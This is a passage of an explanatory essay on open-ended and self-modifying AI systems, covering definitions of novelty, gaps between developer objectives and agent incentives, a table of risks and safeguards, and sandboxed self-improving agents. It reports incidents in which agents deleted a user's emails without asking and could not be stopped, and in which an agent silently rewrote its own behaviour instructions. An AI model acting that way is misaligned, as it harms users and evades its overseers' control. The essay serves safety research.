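They support their approach with an experiment. Biologists had wondered whether predators could evolve to limit their own numbers. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles laid eggs less successfully, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, but none evolved to eat less. The result is a reason not to expect a selection process to find a pleasant solution, but the experiment didn't test the effects of curiosity or of training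 on human writing.

Researchers could test parts of Musk's argument on a small scale by rewarding an agent for learning about simulated creatures that keep evolving. The agent could watch, dissect, copy or replace the creatures. By varying the penalty for each option, researchers could find out when the agent leaves the creatures alone and whether it loses interest as it gets better at predicting them. The agent would be far weaker than the AI Musk has in mind, but observing its choices would provide better evidence than guessing what it would do.

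### Systems that keep producing new things

Researchers in a neighbouring field worry less about what a curious AI would want than about what happens when a system keeps inventing. An open-ended system has no fixed final goal, and Hughes and colleagues define it by two conditions. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The conditions are:

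- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here E means the average over chance. For example, an engineer who has seen ten aircraft designs might predict the eleventh with an error of 1 and the thirtieth with an error of 5. If she studies the first 29, her error on the thirtieth falls to 2. Plain static fails the test because it stops being novel once the observer knows it is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

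Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. It has to discover things that people don't know, and it can't do this indefinitely by studying a fixed set of human data. It needs to propose explanations, test them and throw out the bad ones. They also think people will need such discoveries to manage the risks of superhuman AI.

A system can produce novelty because of how its developers set up its training, even if no agent in it is curious. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that were new to human experts, although its training rewarded it only for winning at Go. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before it levelled off.

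A developer has less control over an open-ended AI system than over one with a single goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain this by distinguishing three levels. The ideal objective is what the developer hopes for, the explicit incentives are what the system selects for, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. The last two can differ, as when evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

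Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a failure. They think much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because people stopped serving evolution's aims. Open-ended AI therefore fits poorly with safety research that tries to keep an AI's goals the same as its designer's. It would be good if an AI abandoned a bad goal, but it might abandon a good one in the same way.

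They suggest several experiments to test how far people can steer these systems. Researchers could run a system for a while, make copies and see how far the copies drift apart. They could train agents in a crude simulation and test them in a more accurate one. They could also look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. The last test is especially relevant to curiosity because exploring can be fatal, as Cohen and colleagues showed.

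### Seven risks and their proposed safeguards

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) lists seven risks. The table pairs each one with a safeguard discussed in the paper.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Later products are harder to foresee, and some may be dangerous | Watch the system as it runs and keep it close to behaviour known to be safe |
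| Creativity against control | Instructions go out of date as the system changes | Broad rules that apply in any situation |
| Misalignment | The system's values change after it passes a safety test | Repeat and update its safety training |
| Poor traceability | Nobody can reproduce or explain a result | Readable reasoning, and limits on how complex each new product can be |
| Wasted resources | The system runs for a long time and finds little | Spending limits that adjust as it runs |
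| Harm to society | Inventions arrive faster than people can absorb them | Human oversight and outside audits |
| Trade-offs | Developers gain speed and novelty at the expense of safety | An explicit choice for each use, with more caution in medicine than in art |

The definition implies that a system will be unpredictable, but it doesn't imply that the system will be dangerous. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but they couldn't hurt anyone because they were all legal moves in a board game. The danger depends on what the system can affect, which is why Sheth and colleagues also recommend restricting its real-world actions.

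They also say that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and a better monitoring program might make a system safer without slowing it down.

Sheth and colleagues cite incidents involving OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, as evidence of these risks. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after the program that shortened its conversation history dropped an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop the agent remotely. In another case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

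Neither agent was clearly looking for novelty. The first was carrying out its task after forgetting a safety instruction. These cases are good evidence that a safety test can go out of date when an agent runs for a long time or edits its own instructions. They are much weaker evidence about curiosity, since an agent without any could fail in the same ways.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Since Ecoffet and colleagues wrote, researchers have built coding agents that repeatedly modify their own code to improve it, as described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The researchers found no harmful behaviour, and most of the changes concerned coding ability. They suggest that the same process could make agents safer or easier to understand, but warn that repeated changes could make an agent's workings too complicated for people to follow.

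*Hyperagents* (2026) warns that systems like the one it describes could change faster than people can check them. In its experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and measures in advance, so the agents could not decide what counted as progress. The experiments are therefore a poor test of Musk's proposal, but they show how developers can get some of the benefits of open-ended search while still choosing the goal themselves.

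The main safeguard so far is isolation. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the agents edited and tested themselves in sealed containers, with no network access and no ability to change the host computer's files. A bad edit can still pass from one version of an agent to its descendants, so a mistake may last much longer than in an ordinary program. The researchers did not run dedicated safety audits of the resulting agents, and they call for a new review before anyone uses such agents outside a sandbox.
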